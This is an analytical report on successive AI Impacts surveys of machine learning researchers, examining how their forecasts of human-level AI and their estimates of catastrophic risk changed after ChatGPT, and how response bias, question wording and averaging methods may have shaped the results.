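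Of the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. A task's date moves a year later if people expect the same wait as they did the year before, which helps explain the 11. The survey also includes old tasks that its authors think AI can already do, and these have almost no room to move earlier. Similar reasons apply to the 15 tasks with later dates than in 2016. Many of these are hard for AI only under strict conditions, such as learning Go from no more games than a human professional plays, and their dates have to move later if they remain undone.

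The table shows how much the average answer changed for some tasks and occupations, using the same test as for HLMI. A positive number means researchers in 2023 expected a shorter wait.

| Task or occupation | Years sooner in 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job of an AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Do the job of a surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
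| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Win a 5 km street race with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Prove publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Do the job of a truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
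| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

These differences seem to be in waiting time, so a change of about one year leaves the calendar date where it was.

The forecasts changed roughly as one would expect from people who had spent a year with chatbots. The forecast for writing a bestseller changed the most, and AI Impacts notes that the expected wait fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. The forecast for answering difficult questions also moved earlier, while those for laundry, LEGO and truck driving hardly changed. Forecasts for the nine of 32 tasks that involve translating, answering questions or writing prose changed by an average of 2.8 years, compared with 0.8 years for the seven that consist of playing games.

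Distance could still explain some of this. Bestsellers were much further away than Angry Birds in the 2022 forecasts, so the same percentage cut would move them by more years. But the average forecast for publishable theorems did not change, and they were distant too. In 2023 researchers placed them some 20 years after the bestseller, about as far off as HLMI. That suggests researchers changed their minds about particular abilities rather than shortening every forecast. However, the interval for the change runs from 7 years later to 7 years sooner, so the theorem forecast could have moved by several years without the survey detecting it.

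Two other results fit this pattern less well. The forecast for the robot race moved by 3.5 years, although ChatGPT provides little evidence about how fast a machine can run. The forecast for the high-school essay, perhaps the task ChatGPT was most famous for, moved by only 1.2 years, probably because researchers already thought it was close. Only seven of the 32 task changes are statistically significant on their own at the 5% level. All seven are towards earlier dates, and chance alone would produce only one or two significant results, in either direction, so the overall shift is probably real. With this many tests, though, the ranking of individual tasks is unreliable.

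The largest change in the table is to the respondents' forecast for their own job. They moved the automation of AI research about 25 years earlier, and it is the only one of the four occupations with an earlier date than in 2016. GPT-4 could write working code, which is a large part of many respondents' work, so they were in a good position to judge. They still expected the automation of AI researchers to come after HLMI, which is the same puzzle as the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

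### Beliefs that stayed the same

If researchers had concluded that AI progress was speeding up, other answers should have changed along with the dates. Respondents also reported whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The typical respondent had worked in an area for five years, so for many of them in 2023 the second half included both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The four-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is small compared with the one-third reduction in the expected wait for HLMI. Perhaps researchers outside language modelling saw the breakthrough as happening in someone else's area, and changed their view of AI in general but not of their own work.

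Respondents also estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their area has covered since they joined it, which gives a rough timeline if progress continues at the same pace. For example, an area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15. In 2023 the median projection of this kind was 19 years. When asked directly, researchers gave a combined forecast for HLMI that had come close to this, at 24 years, but their forecast for FAOL was much longer, at 93 years. However, nobody knows how many separate areas have to reach human level before AI as a whole does.

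Researchers' expectations for the period after HLMI did not change either. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within those two years. The news had changed when researchers expected HLMI to arrive, but the risk questions depend more on what they expected to follow it.

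### The December 2024 answers

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, about fourteen months after the third round. The gap between the second and third rounds was nearly the same length.

The HLMI date moved another five years earlier and the FAOL date another 18. This shortened the expected wait by about 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, compared with 35% for both in the previous interval. That the dates kept moving earlier, though more slowly, counts against the idea that researchers gave early dates in October 2023 because they were caught up in that year's excitement, which should have faded by the later survey. However, new systems kept appearing, so the later answers also reflect new evidence. Grace and colleagues mention Google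 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the summer of 2024.

The researchers gave the 2042 date long before it was published, and they had not yet seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

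## Risk and concern in the same surveys

The researchers who brought their date for HLMI 13 years closer in October 2023 also estimated how likely advanced AI was to end in catastrophe. One of those estimates went down, although they should have gone up if the year's news had frightened the researchers. The first clear rise came in December 2024.

### How the survey asks about catastrophe

Almost every respondent answers the question about how positive or negative they expect HLMI's overall impact "on humanity, in the long run" to be. The five outcomes range from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

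Each respondent also gets one of the three direct questions. In the general version, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similarly severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third version adds the 100-year limit.

Grace and colleagues give these results for the two rounds on either side of ChatGPT:

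| Question | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run value: "extremely bad" | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction, general | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction, loss of control | 162 | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction within 100 years | not asked | 655 | – | 5% | 41% |

For 2024, Portfolio reports a combined total of 1,489 answers to the three direct questions. If AI Impacts split the sample as it did in 2023, about 750 of those people saw the general version.

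The value question produces lower estimates than the direct ones. In 2023 its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question was about 16%. One would expect the opposite, because the value question assumes that HLMI arrives and the direct question doesn't. The difference is probably due to the format, since respondents divide 100% among five outcomes on the value question but give a single probability on the direct one. Some respondents may also think that permanent disempowerment would not be "extremely bad", for instance if the machines in charge treated people well.

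The 100-year limit seems to lower the answers a little, with 41% of people giving at least 10%, compared with 47% without the limit. A respondent could consistently place some of the risk beyond the limit if they think AI becomes dangerous only once labor is fully automated, which the same survey put 93 years away. A reader commenting on the blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, though, thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

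Other changes of wording can affect answers far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the form gave the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues think machine learning researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers, but don't rule out a similar effect.

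### A steady median and a falling mean

Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who put it at 10% or higher fell from 48% of 559 people to 38% of 2,704. That drop is more than four times its standard error, so random sampling probably doesn't explain it.

A new answer format doesn't seem to be the explanation. Respondents in both rounds gave probabilities to the same five outcomes, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the web page for the third round, mentions only minor differences from the 2022 questions. A change in the form's layout could still have had some effect.

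The drop is also weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. Grace and colleagues describe a slight move away from extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so respondents in 2023 put more probability on the outcomes in between.

A high probability for "extremely bad" can reflect uncertainty as much as pessimism. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A respondent who gives each extreme 10% may simply have no idea how HLMI will turn out. If she later gives each 5%, she has become more confident that the outcome will be fairly ordinary, but not necessarily more hopeful.

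### Why the median doubled in 2024

In December 2024 the median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, according to Portfolio, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose less, from about 16% to 18.3%, so the doubled median does not show that researchers had become twice as worried.

The two statistics moved so differently because people answer in round numbers. They say 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, but hardly ever 7%, and the median has to be one of the answers people gave or, rarely, halfway between two of them.

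Of every 100 researchers in the 2023 survey, 47 answered 10% or more. With the 100 answers in order, the middle two were both 5%, so the median was 5%. If four people had answered 10% instead of 5%, 51 would have been at 10% or more and the median would have doubled to 10%. The mean would have risen by a fifth of a percentage point.

The same effect probably explains why the loss-of-control question has a higher median than the general one. In 2023, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, compared with 47% on the general one. That four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

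Chance could easily have produced a similar jump on the 2022 value question. Of the 559 respondents, 48% answered 10% or more, so the median would have been 10% if about a dozen others had done the same. It would then have looked in 2023 as if researchers had halved their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after ChatGPT.

Shares are therefore a better guide than medians. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered a direct question gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was about 46.5%, which is the average of 47%, 51% and 41% weighted by the number of people who answered each version of the question. The share therefore rose by four or five points, which is much less than a doubling. If AI Impacts kept the same mix of questions, the rise is a little under three times its standard error, so it is probably a real difference between the two samples.

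Under Bayes' rule, the strength of new evidence is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. The median's rise from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 2.1, while the mean's rise from 16% to 18.3% multiplies them by less than 1.2. If the mean better summarizes the field, researchers in December 2024 answered as if they had seen fairly weak new evidence of danger.

Press coverage has also confused the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 median of 5% as the mean prediction, although the mean was about three times as high. A minority of respondents give very large probabilities, which pull the mean well above the median, and neither number describes a typical researcher especially well.

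Portfolio reports the 2024 risk estimates from the direct questions but not from the value question. The fall between 2022 and 2023 therefore comes from one question and the rise between 2023 and 2024 from others, so together they don't show a decline and recovery in the same measure.

### Did concern rise after ChatGPT?

The surveys include several measures of concern besides the probability of extinction. A researcher might think extinction is very unlikely and still want much more work on safety, or put it at 20% and want AI to progress faster because she expects it to cure diseases. In this table, a dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

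| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Extinction (general), median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction (general), mean | – | – | about 16% | 18.3% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
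| Blame concerns largely or almost entirely on misunderstanding | – | 59% | 55% | – |
| Most optimistic if progress is slower | – | – | 35% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if progress is faster | – | – | 39% | 34% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | – | – | 86% | 83% |

Support for safety research has grown the most, but nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT. The survey defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. About half of respondents wanted society to prioritize it more in 2016, and about two thirds did in 2022. The two-point rise in 2023 could easily be due to chance, since only 263 people answered this question in 2022.

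The change may even have happened before GPT-3. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also found that 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed favoured giving safety a higher priority, in a survey that Grace and colleagues date to 2019. That survey described safety more broadly, as including making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which fewer people would object to. Still, the matching figures suggest that ChatGPT had little to do with the change.

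Respondents answer this question relative to the present. If society paid more attention to AI safety in 2024 than in 2016, as seems likely, a respondent who asked for "more" both times was asking for a higher level the second time. The share could therefore stay at 70% even if people came to want somewhat more safety research.

The survey also asked about a concern raised by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. These ratings had risen since 2016, but the 2022 answers already showed the same pattern.

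Respondents did not generally think that Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems, and this did not change much in 2023. That is odd, because a problem that will matter when HLMI arrives should have become more valuable to work on now that HLMI is expected in 24 years rather than 37. Either researchers did not make the connection, or they think useful work on the problem has to wait until HLMI is closer.

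The share of respondents who blamed worries about AI risk largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings fell from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. This is a slight shift toward more concern, but with 671 answers in 2023, it could be chance. The fall was strikingly small given that Bengio, who clearly understands AI research, signed a statement about extinction that year. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of misunderstandings among the general public, in which case Bengio's signature would not have been relevant to their answers.

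AI Impacts first asked about the preferred speed of progress in 2023, so the answers can't be used to measure ChatGPT's effect. Respondents were asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Opinion was split in both 2023 and 2024. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total who wanted slower progress hardly changed, so the increase seems to have come mostly from "somewhat slower". The share who wanted faster progress fell by five percentage points.

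The survey has also asked about specific scenarios since 2023, and concern about these fell slightly over the same fourteen months in which the median probability of extinction doubled. Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern fell from 86% to 83% for the spread of false information and from 79% to 77% for the manipulation of public opinion.

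The 2024 answers contain another mismatch. Of those who answered a direct question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, a risk that seems to deserve more than "a little concern". But only 46% and 43% of respondents thought that substantial or extreme concern was justified for the two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals.

These answers could be consistent, because the scenarios stop after thirty years, while most people who answered an extinction question were given a longer period or no limit. Respondents could also expect the catastrophe to come from misuse. Around 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. But some respondents may have typed "10%" to mean "unlikely, but who knows" without thinking about what a 10% chance of extinction would mean. If so,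 small changes in these percentages are weak evidence of how worried anyone is.

On this evidence, the claim that machine learning researchers became more concerned after ChatGPT is wrong for 2023, or at least unsupported. None of the measures that AI Impacts took in both 2022 and 2023 rose by more than chance could explain, and the only large change was a decrease. The 2024 evidence supports the claim more strongly, but only on the probability of extinction and the small group who want much slower progress.

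Much of the movement towards concern happened earlier, between 2016 and 2022. Support for safety research rose by 19 points, and respondents came to see Russell's problem as more important and more difficult. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell to 10%, from the 20% that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported for the first round. The HLMI date moved by only one year. Researchers' general attitude to safety therefore changed before their timelines did, and the usual summary, that timelines moved first and risk followed, holds only for the extinction probabilities.

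### Why timelines moved before extinction estimates

ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have mostly changed when researchers expect HLMI to arrive, while their expectations for the period after it stayed the same. One survey question describes an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

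This explains why the median stayed at 5% in 2023, but not why the mean fell. It also doesn't easily explain the rise in 2024, unless researchers had by then learned something new about the dangers of AI as well as its timing, or had begun to worry that too little time was left to make AI safe.

Some researchers probably found ChatGPT reassuring, but this doesn't look like the main reason that respondents' probability of extremely bad outcomes fell. Anyone who had worried that a machine would follow instructions with disastrous literalness could now see that ChatGPT usually interpreted even clumsy requests correctly. If respondents had taken this as evidence that Russell's problem was easier than they had feared, they should also have given extremely good outcomes a higher probability and rated the problem as less important or less difficult, but they did neither.

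A delayed reaction is also plausible. A researcher can revise her timeline after an afternoon with GPT-4, because she can see what it does. To revise her estimate of extinction risk, she also has to think about what goals such systems might have, whether anyone could correct them, and what would happen if nobody could. Most respondents in 2023 had not given these questions much thought, and the survey reached them only seven months after GPT-4. By December 2024 they had had another fourteen months to consider them.

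However, this explanation would fit almost any late rise. New models also came out during 2024, and a slow response to GPT-4 would look the same in the data as a quick response to the newer models. Researchers who had slowly become alarmed should also have wanted more safety research and worried more about AI systems with the wrong goals. But support for safety research rose by only two points in 2024, though it had plenty of room to rise further.

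Small samples may explain much of the mismatch in timing for the direct questions. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, and 162 answered the one about loss of control. With 149 respondents, a share near half has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way. The share of the field that would have said 10% or more in 2022 could therefore have been well below or well above the 47% of 2023. Individual answers can also shift the means noticeably. One person answering 90% instead of 10% would have raised the 2022 mean by about half a percentage point.

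The direct questions therefore could not have detected a change in 2023 as large as the one that took the median to 10% a year later. If the share of researchers answering 10% or more had risen steadily, say from 44% to 47% and then 51%, the medians would have been 5%, 5% and 10%. Opinion would have seemed to stay the same for a year and then shift suddenly. The HLMI date moves smoothly because it comes from an average of everyone's curves. Part of the apparent lag could come from comparing it with a median that moves in jumps.

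A gradual rise in risk estimates is hard to reconcile with the answers to the value question, which came from far larger samples and fell. Of these explanations, only reassurance predicts a fall, and its other predictions failed. The remaining possible explanation is a difference in who answered. In 2022 only 73% of the people who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who finished in 2022 were the ones most interested in AI risk, the 2022 estimates would have been too high, and some of the fall from 14% to 9% would not reflect anyone changing their mind.

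## How much of the change could come from the surveys themselves

The people who dropped out of the 2022 survey matter more for the risk results than for the timelines. In both years, about 90% of those who started the survey gave a usable forecast of either HLMI or FAOL (663 of 738 in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023), so most of the 2022 dropouts must have left after giving their forecasts. But 76% answered the question about HLMI's long-run value in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023.

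If 97% had answered the risk question in 2022 as well, there would have been about 157 more answers. For drop-outs to explain the whole fall in the share answering 10% or more, from 48% to 38%, nearly all of those 157 people would have had to answer below 10%. If a third of them had answered 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 45%. Drop-outs therefore probably explain a few percentage points of the fall in risk estimates and very little of the change in timelines.

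### Who replies

ESPAI's response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, and to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio. Part of the 2024 drop comes from how the rates were calculated, because the 2023 rate leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. If every address is counted, as in 2024, the 2023 rate is 14%. Leaving out the people whom the team invited by mistake in 2024 keeps that year's rate at about 10%, if they replied about as often as everyone else.

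These rates are ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts notes that a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

A survey with an ordinary response rate can still be biased. A reader called lilly, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), objected that the many AI researchers who don't seem very worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered it differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would tend to make the predicted dates too early.

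To see what the first bias could do, suppose that researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe are k times as likely to reply as their colleagues. Then

odds among replies = k × odds in the field.

If 30% of the field would give that answer and k is 2, the odds are 3/7 in the field but 6/7 among the replies, so 46% of the replies come from worried researchers. The survey would then exaggerate concern, as critics say. But if k is 2 in every round and the field's odds rise by half, the odds among the replies also rise by half. A false trend can therefore appear only if k changes between rounds.

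Some results would need a much bigger change in k than others. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extinction rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. Even if no opinions had changed, the share would have risen this much if worried researchers had become 20% more likely to reply, relative to everyone else. Their relative response rate would have had to drop by a third to produce the fall on the value question between 2022 and 2023.

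A change in who replied would less easily produce the shift in timelines. In a simple model, the field has two kinds of researcher, with median waits for HLMI of 15 and 70 years, and each researcher expects a constant annual chance of HLMI. The combined median wait is 37 years if 38% of the sample is of the first kind, and 24 years if 63% is. If nobody changed their mind, people who expected HLMI soon must have become 2.8 times as likely to reply, relative to the others. That figure depends on how divided the field is, and would be 1.7 with median waits of 10 and 100 years.

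A sample with more of these people should also have given earlier dates for nearly everything. But the forecasts for laundry, truck driving and publishable theorems hardly changed, even though the one for bestsellers did.

The 2024 rise in risk estimates is more likely to be affected by this problem, because by then many researchers had heard of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", but even from an invitation that vague, someone who had read those headlines could probably guess that the survey would ask about risk. Worried researchers may have become more willing to take part and irritated sceptics less willing.

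AI Impacts says a tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. It doubts the share is that high and says the effect would be small anyway. But if all of these people are unworried and would otherwise have replied at the usual rate, including them would lower the worried share from 50% to about 46%. That is a small error in the level, but it is as large as the whole rise between 2023 and 2024. A panel that surveyed the same people each time would avoid this problem.

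### What AI Impacts checked

The survey team tries to give people reasons to reply that are unrelated to their opinions. In 2023 it offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. The team has varied the payment over the years, which could change who replies.

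In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the form required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction, so not many of them can have left because of that question.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

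People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. They made up 39% of the HLMI forecasters whose region the team knew. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46% and bring the combined date forward by less than a year. Most other characteristics had no significant relationship with people's answers about HLMI. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they are only about a tenth of the field.

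The team made this comparison only for 2023, so it can't show whether the 2022 sample underrepresented the same groups. The comparison also can't detect differences in opinion between people with the same job, region and citation count, which are the differences critics have in mind.

AI Impacts' best reply to the critics is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for respondents overall. Such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to sound an alarm, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure, though it is weaker evidence about the means and the shares.

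The paper's figures conflict on how much estimates differ with respondents' interest in the subject. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These two groups alone would account for about 1,000 such answers. But only about 1,030 people in the whole sample answered 10% or more, which leaves almost none for the several hundred who had thought a moderate amount. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with a second table, which gives a median of 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. On the direct extinction questions, the medians were 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. Interested respondents probably do give higher estimates, but the difference is probably much smaller than the first table suggests.

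### From two venues to six

If authors at the four venues added in 2023 had always expected HLMI sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors did, the combined forecast would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

The effect of adding venues can be tested because the 2023 data include both researchers who had published at the original venues and researchers who had not. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL, though the table doesn't state which group gave the later dates. About 42% of the 2023 participants had published at neither of the original venues, so including them could have moved the FAOL date by less than three years in either direction, compared with a total shift of 48 years. It could have moved the HLMI date by about a month at most. Among the narrower milestones, the groups differed by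 more than seven months on only two, playing every Atari game (4.5 years) and handling telephone banking (1.3 years).

The table covers only timelines. Grace and colleagues say that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had opinions very similar to those of the full sample on everything else, so the added venues are unlikely to have caused the fall on the value question. For the added venues to explain the whole fall, 48% of the NeurIPS and ICML authors would still have had to answer 10% or more in 2023, compared with only 24% of authors from the added venues. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, so the change in venues doesn't affect the latest comparison.

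### Two ways of asking for a date

The form of the question strongly affects the answers. In 2023 the combined forecast put HLMI 17 years away on the fixed-probabilities form, where respondents supply the years, and 34 years away on the fixed-years form, where they supply the probabilities. Adamczewski shows the same difference in the raw answers, before curve fitting. The median respondent on the first form gave a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent on the second gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

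The same thing happens with a more ordinary milestone, the automation of retail sales work. On the fixed-probabilities form, only about 15% of respondents gave a year later than 2043 for a 50% chance of automation. On the fixed-years form, the median probability of automation by 2043 was 50%.

To see when this could distort a trend, let m be the share of respondents who get the fixed-years form. The combined curve is

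F(t) = m × F_years(t) + (1 − m) × F_probabilities(t).

If nobody's opinion changes and half the forecasts still come from the fixed-years form, the combined curve stays where it is, however far apart the results from the two forms are. If that share falls, the combined date moves earlier. In 2022 the fixed-years form gave a wait of 46 years, the fixed-probabilities form gave 29, and the combined wait was 37. If everyone in 2023 had received the fixed-probabilities form, the wait would have dropped to 29 years with no change of opinion, but that would explain only 8 of the 13 years by which it fell. The 2023 forecasts were split almost evenly, with 837 from the fixed-years form and 875 from the fixed-probabilities form.

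The two question forms leave some doubt about the size of the change. The wait fell by 12 years on both, which is a 41% cut on the fixed-probabilities form but only 26% on the fixed-years form. One possible reason is that the fixed-years form always asks about 10, 20 and 40 years from now. If some people spread their answers over whatever range a form offers, their forecasts will change less than their beliefs. The fixed-probabilities form could instead overstate the change, because people who have to name a year may be more influenced by dates they have seen in the news.

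### The gap between tasks and occupations

The gap of about 70 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates is an even larger effect of wording, if the two definitions describe the same event. Grace and colleagues point to two differences besides the definitions.

Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects wars or economic collapse could give FAOL a later date. But that expectation would have to be very common to explain the gap. By Adamczewski's figures, people on the fixed-years form gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years and gave FAOL 25% within 50. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to think it more likely than not that something will stop AI research within 50 years. They probably don't believe that, since their median estimate for extinction is 5%.

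The other difference is the order of the questions. Just before the FAOL question, people name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a difficult case in mind. Someone who reads "every task" in the HLMI question may instead picture a typical task and forget the hardest ones. Researchers could test this by asking some people about FAOL first.

Whatever the cause, the gap can't have produced the change between rounds, because each question's date moved from its own earlier date. The mix of questions was also steady, with HLMI supplying 70% of the usable forecasts in 2022 and 69% in 2023.

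The gap affects what the public hears. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### Averaging the answers

AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities, which could matter because respondents disagree so much. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead. The median curve is lower than the average in the early years and higher in the later ones, so it makes the field look more certain about when HLMI will arrive, but the date for a 50% chance hardly changes.

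Adamczewski also considered a method that gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary average does. For two people, it multiplies their odds and takes the square root. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, while this method gives 1.0%. The method fails on the survey data because many people's probabilities are 0% or 100%, and one such answer can decide the whole result. When Adamczewski replaced everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%, the method gave roughly the same forecast as the ordinary average.

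Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking one question, so he pools the answers with equal weight. This changed the headline date more than any of his other decisions. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 2047 if only the HLMI answers are counted and 2116 if only the FAOL answers are. Fitting other curves to the answers makes almost no difference.

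Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 round, so his work doesn't directly test the fall from 2022. There are good reasons to think the fall would still appear with other methods of analysis. AI Impacts averaged the answers in the same way in both years, and the 50% dates aren't very sensitive to the method. Yuen's test also showed a significant fall in the wait for HLMI, and it uses the years that people typed in rather than the curves.

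The team did change one detail of the processing. In 2022 it replaced answers of "never" with the longest wait any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it replaced them with 100 million years. This change could only have made the 2023 dates later, so it can't explain why they moved earlier.

The median may be a worse choice than an average for comparing surveys from different years. Adamczewski found that many respondents give FAOL almost no chance by 2080 or 2100, while many others treat it as nearly certain. With opinion split this way, a few people switching sides can move the median date by decades, whereas an average changes in proportion to the number who switch. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

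AI Impacts seems to have kept its old method for calculating the HLMI and FAOL dates in the 2024 round, so a change of method probably didn't distort the comparison with 2023. It had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, but Portfolio reports separate dates for HLMI and FAOL and still gives 2047 for the 2023 round.

### Who belongs to the field

Survey results can also change because who works in the field changes. People who entered machine learning because ChatGPT impressed them would probably give early dates, and enough of them could shift the results.

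People drawn into the field by ChatGPT can't explain the shift in 2023. AI Impacts sent its October 2023 survey to people who had published in 2022, and researchers had already written nearly all of that year's papers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The December 2024 survey drew on papers from 2023, so it could include some people whom ChatGPT had attracted. The list had about 20,000 addresses in both rounds, but many of the people on it could have changed.

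The 2023 answers give some idea of what each change in membership would do.

| Change in the sample | Effect on HLMI date | Effect on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| More newcomers | None detected | Slightly higher |
| More people who studied in Asia | Earlier | Higher |
| More AI safety researchers | Probably earlier | Higher |
| Fewer frontier-company researchers | Probably later | Unclear |

Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field and HLMI forecasts, but they knew how long forecasters had been in the field for only about 200 of them. Newcomers seem a little more worried. In the full sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their current field and 48% of those with at least twenty. If the share of people with less than five years' experience rose by ten percentage points,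 the 58% would rise by less than one percentage point.

A ten-point rise in the share of respondents who studied in Asia would bring the HLMI date forward by about a year. It could have a more visible effect on the risk estimate, because the median probability of extinction was 10% among respondents who studied in Asia and 5% among those who studied in Europe or North America. The overall median was so close to the boundary between 5% and 10% in 2023 that even a modest change in where respondents studied could have helped raise it to 10% in 2024.

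A larger share of safety researchers among respondents could also have raised the 2024 risk estimates, but probably not by enough to explain the whole rise. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction rose from 46.5% to 51%. If every safety researcher gave at least 10%, and the additional ones replaced typical respondents, safety researchers' share of the sample would have had to grow by eight or nine percentage points to produce that rise. Their share in 2023 was probably below 10%, so it would have had to at least nearly double in fourteen months.

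Losing frontier-company researchers from the sample probably shifts timelines in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that the median expert in a separate forecasting project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, expects much less progress than the leaders of the main AI laboratories do. If the laboratories' researchers agree with their leaders, their absence makes the survey's combined date later, and the field as a whole has moved further than the survey shows. This is weak evidence, because company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress and their staff may be more cautious.

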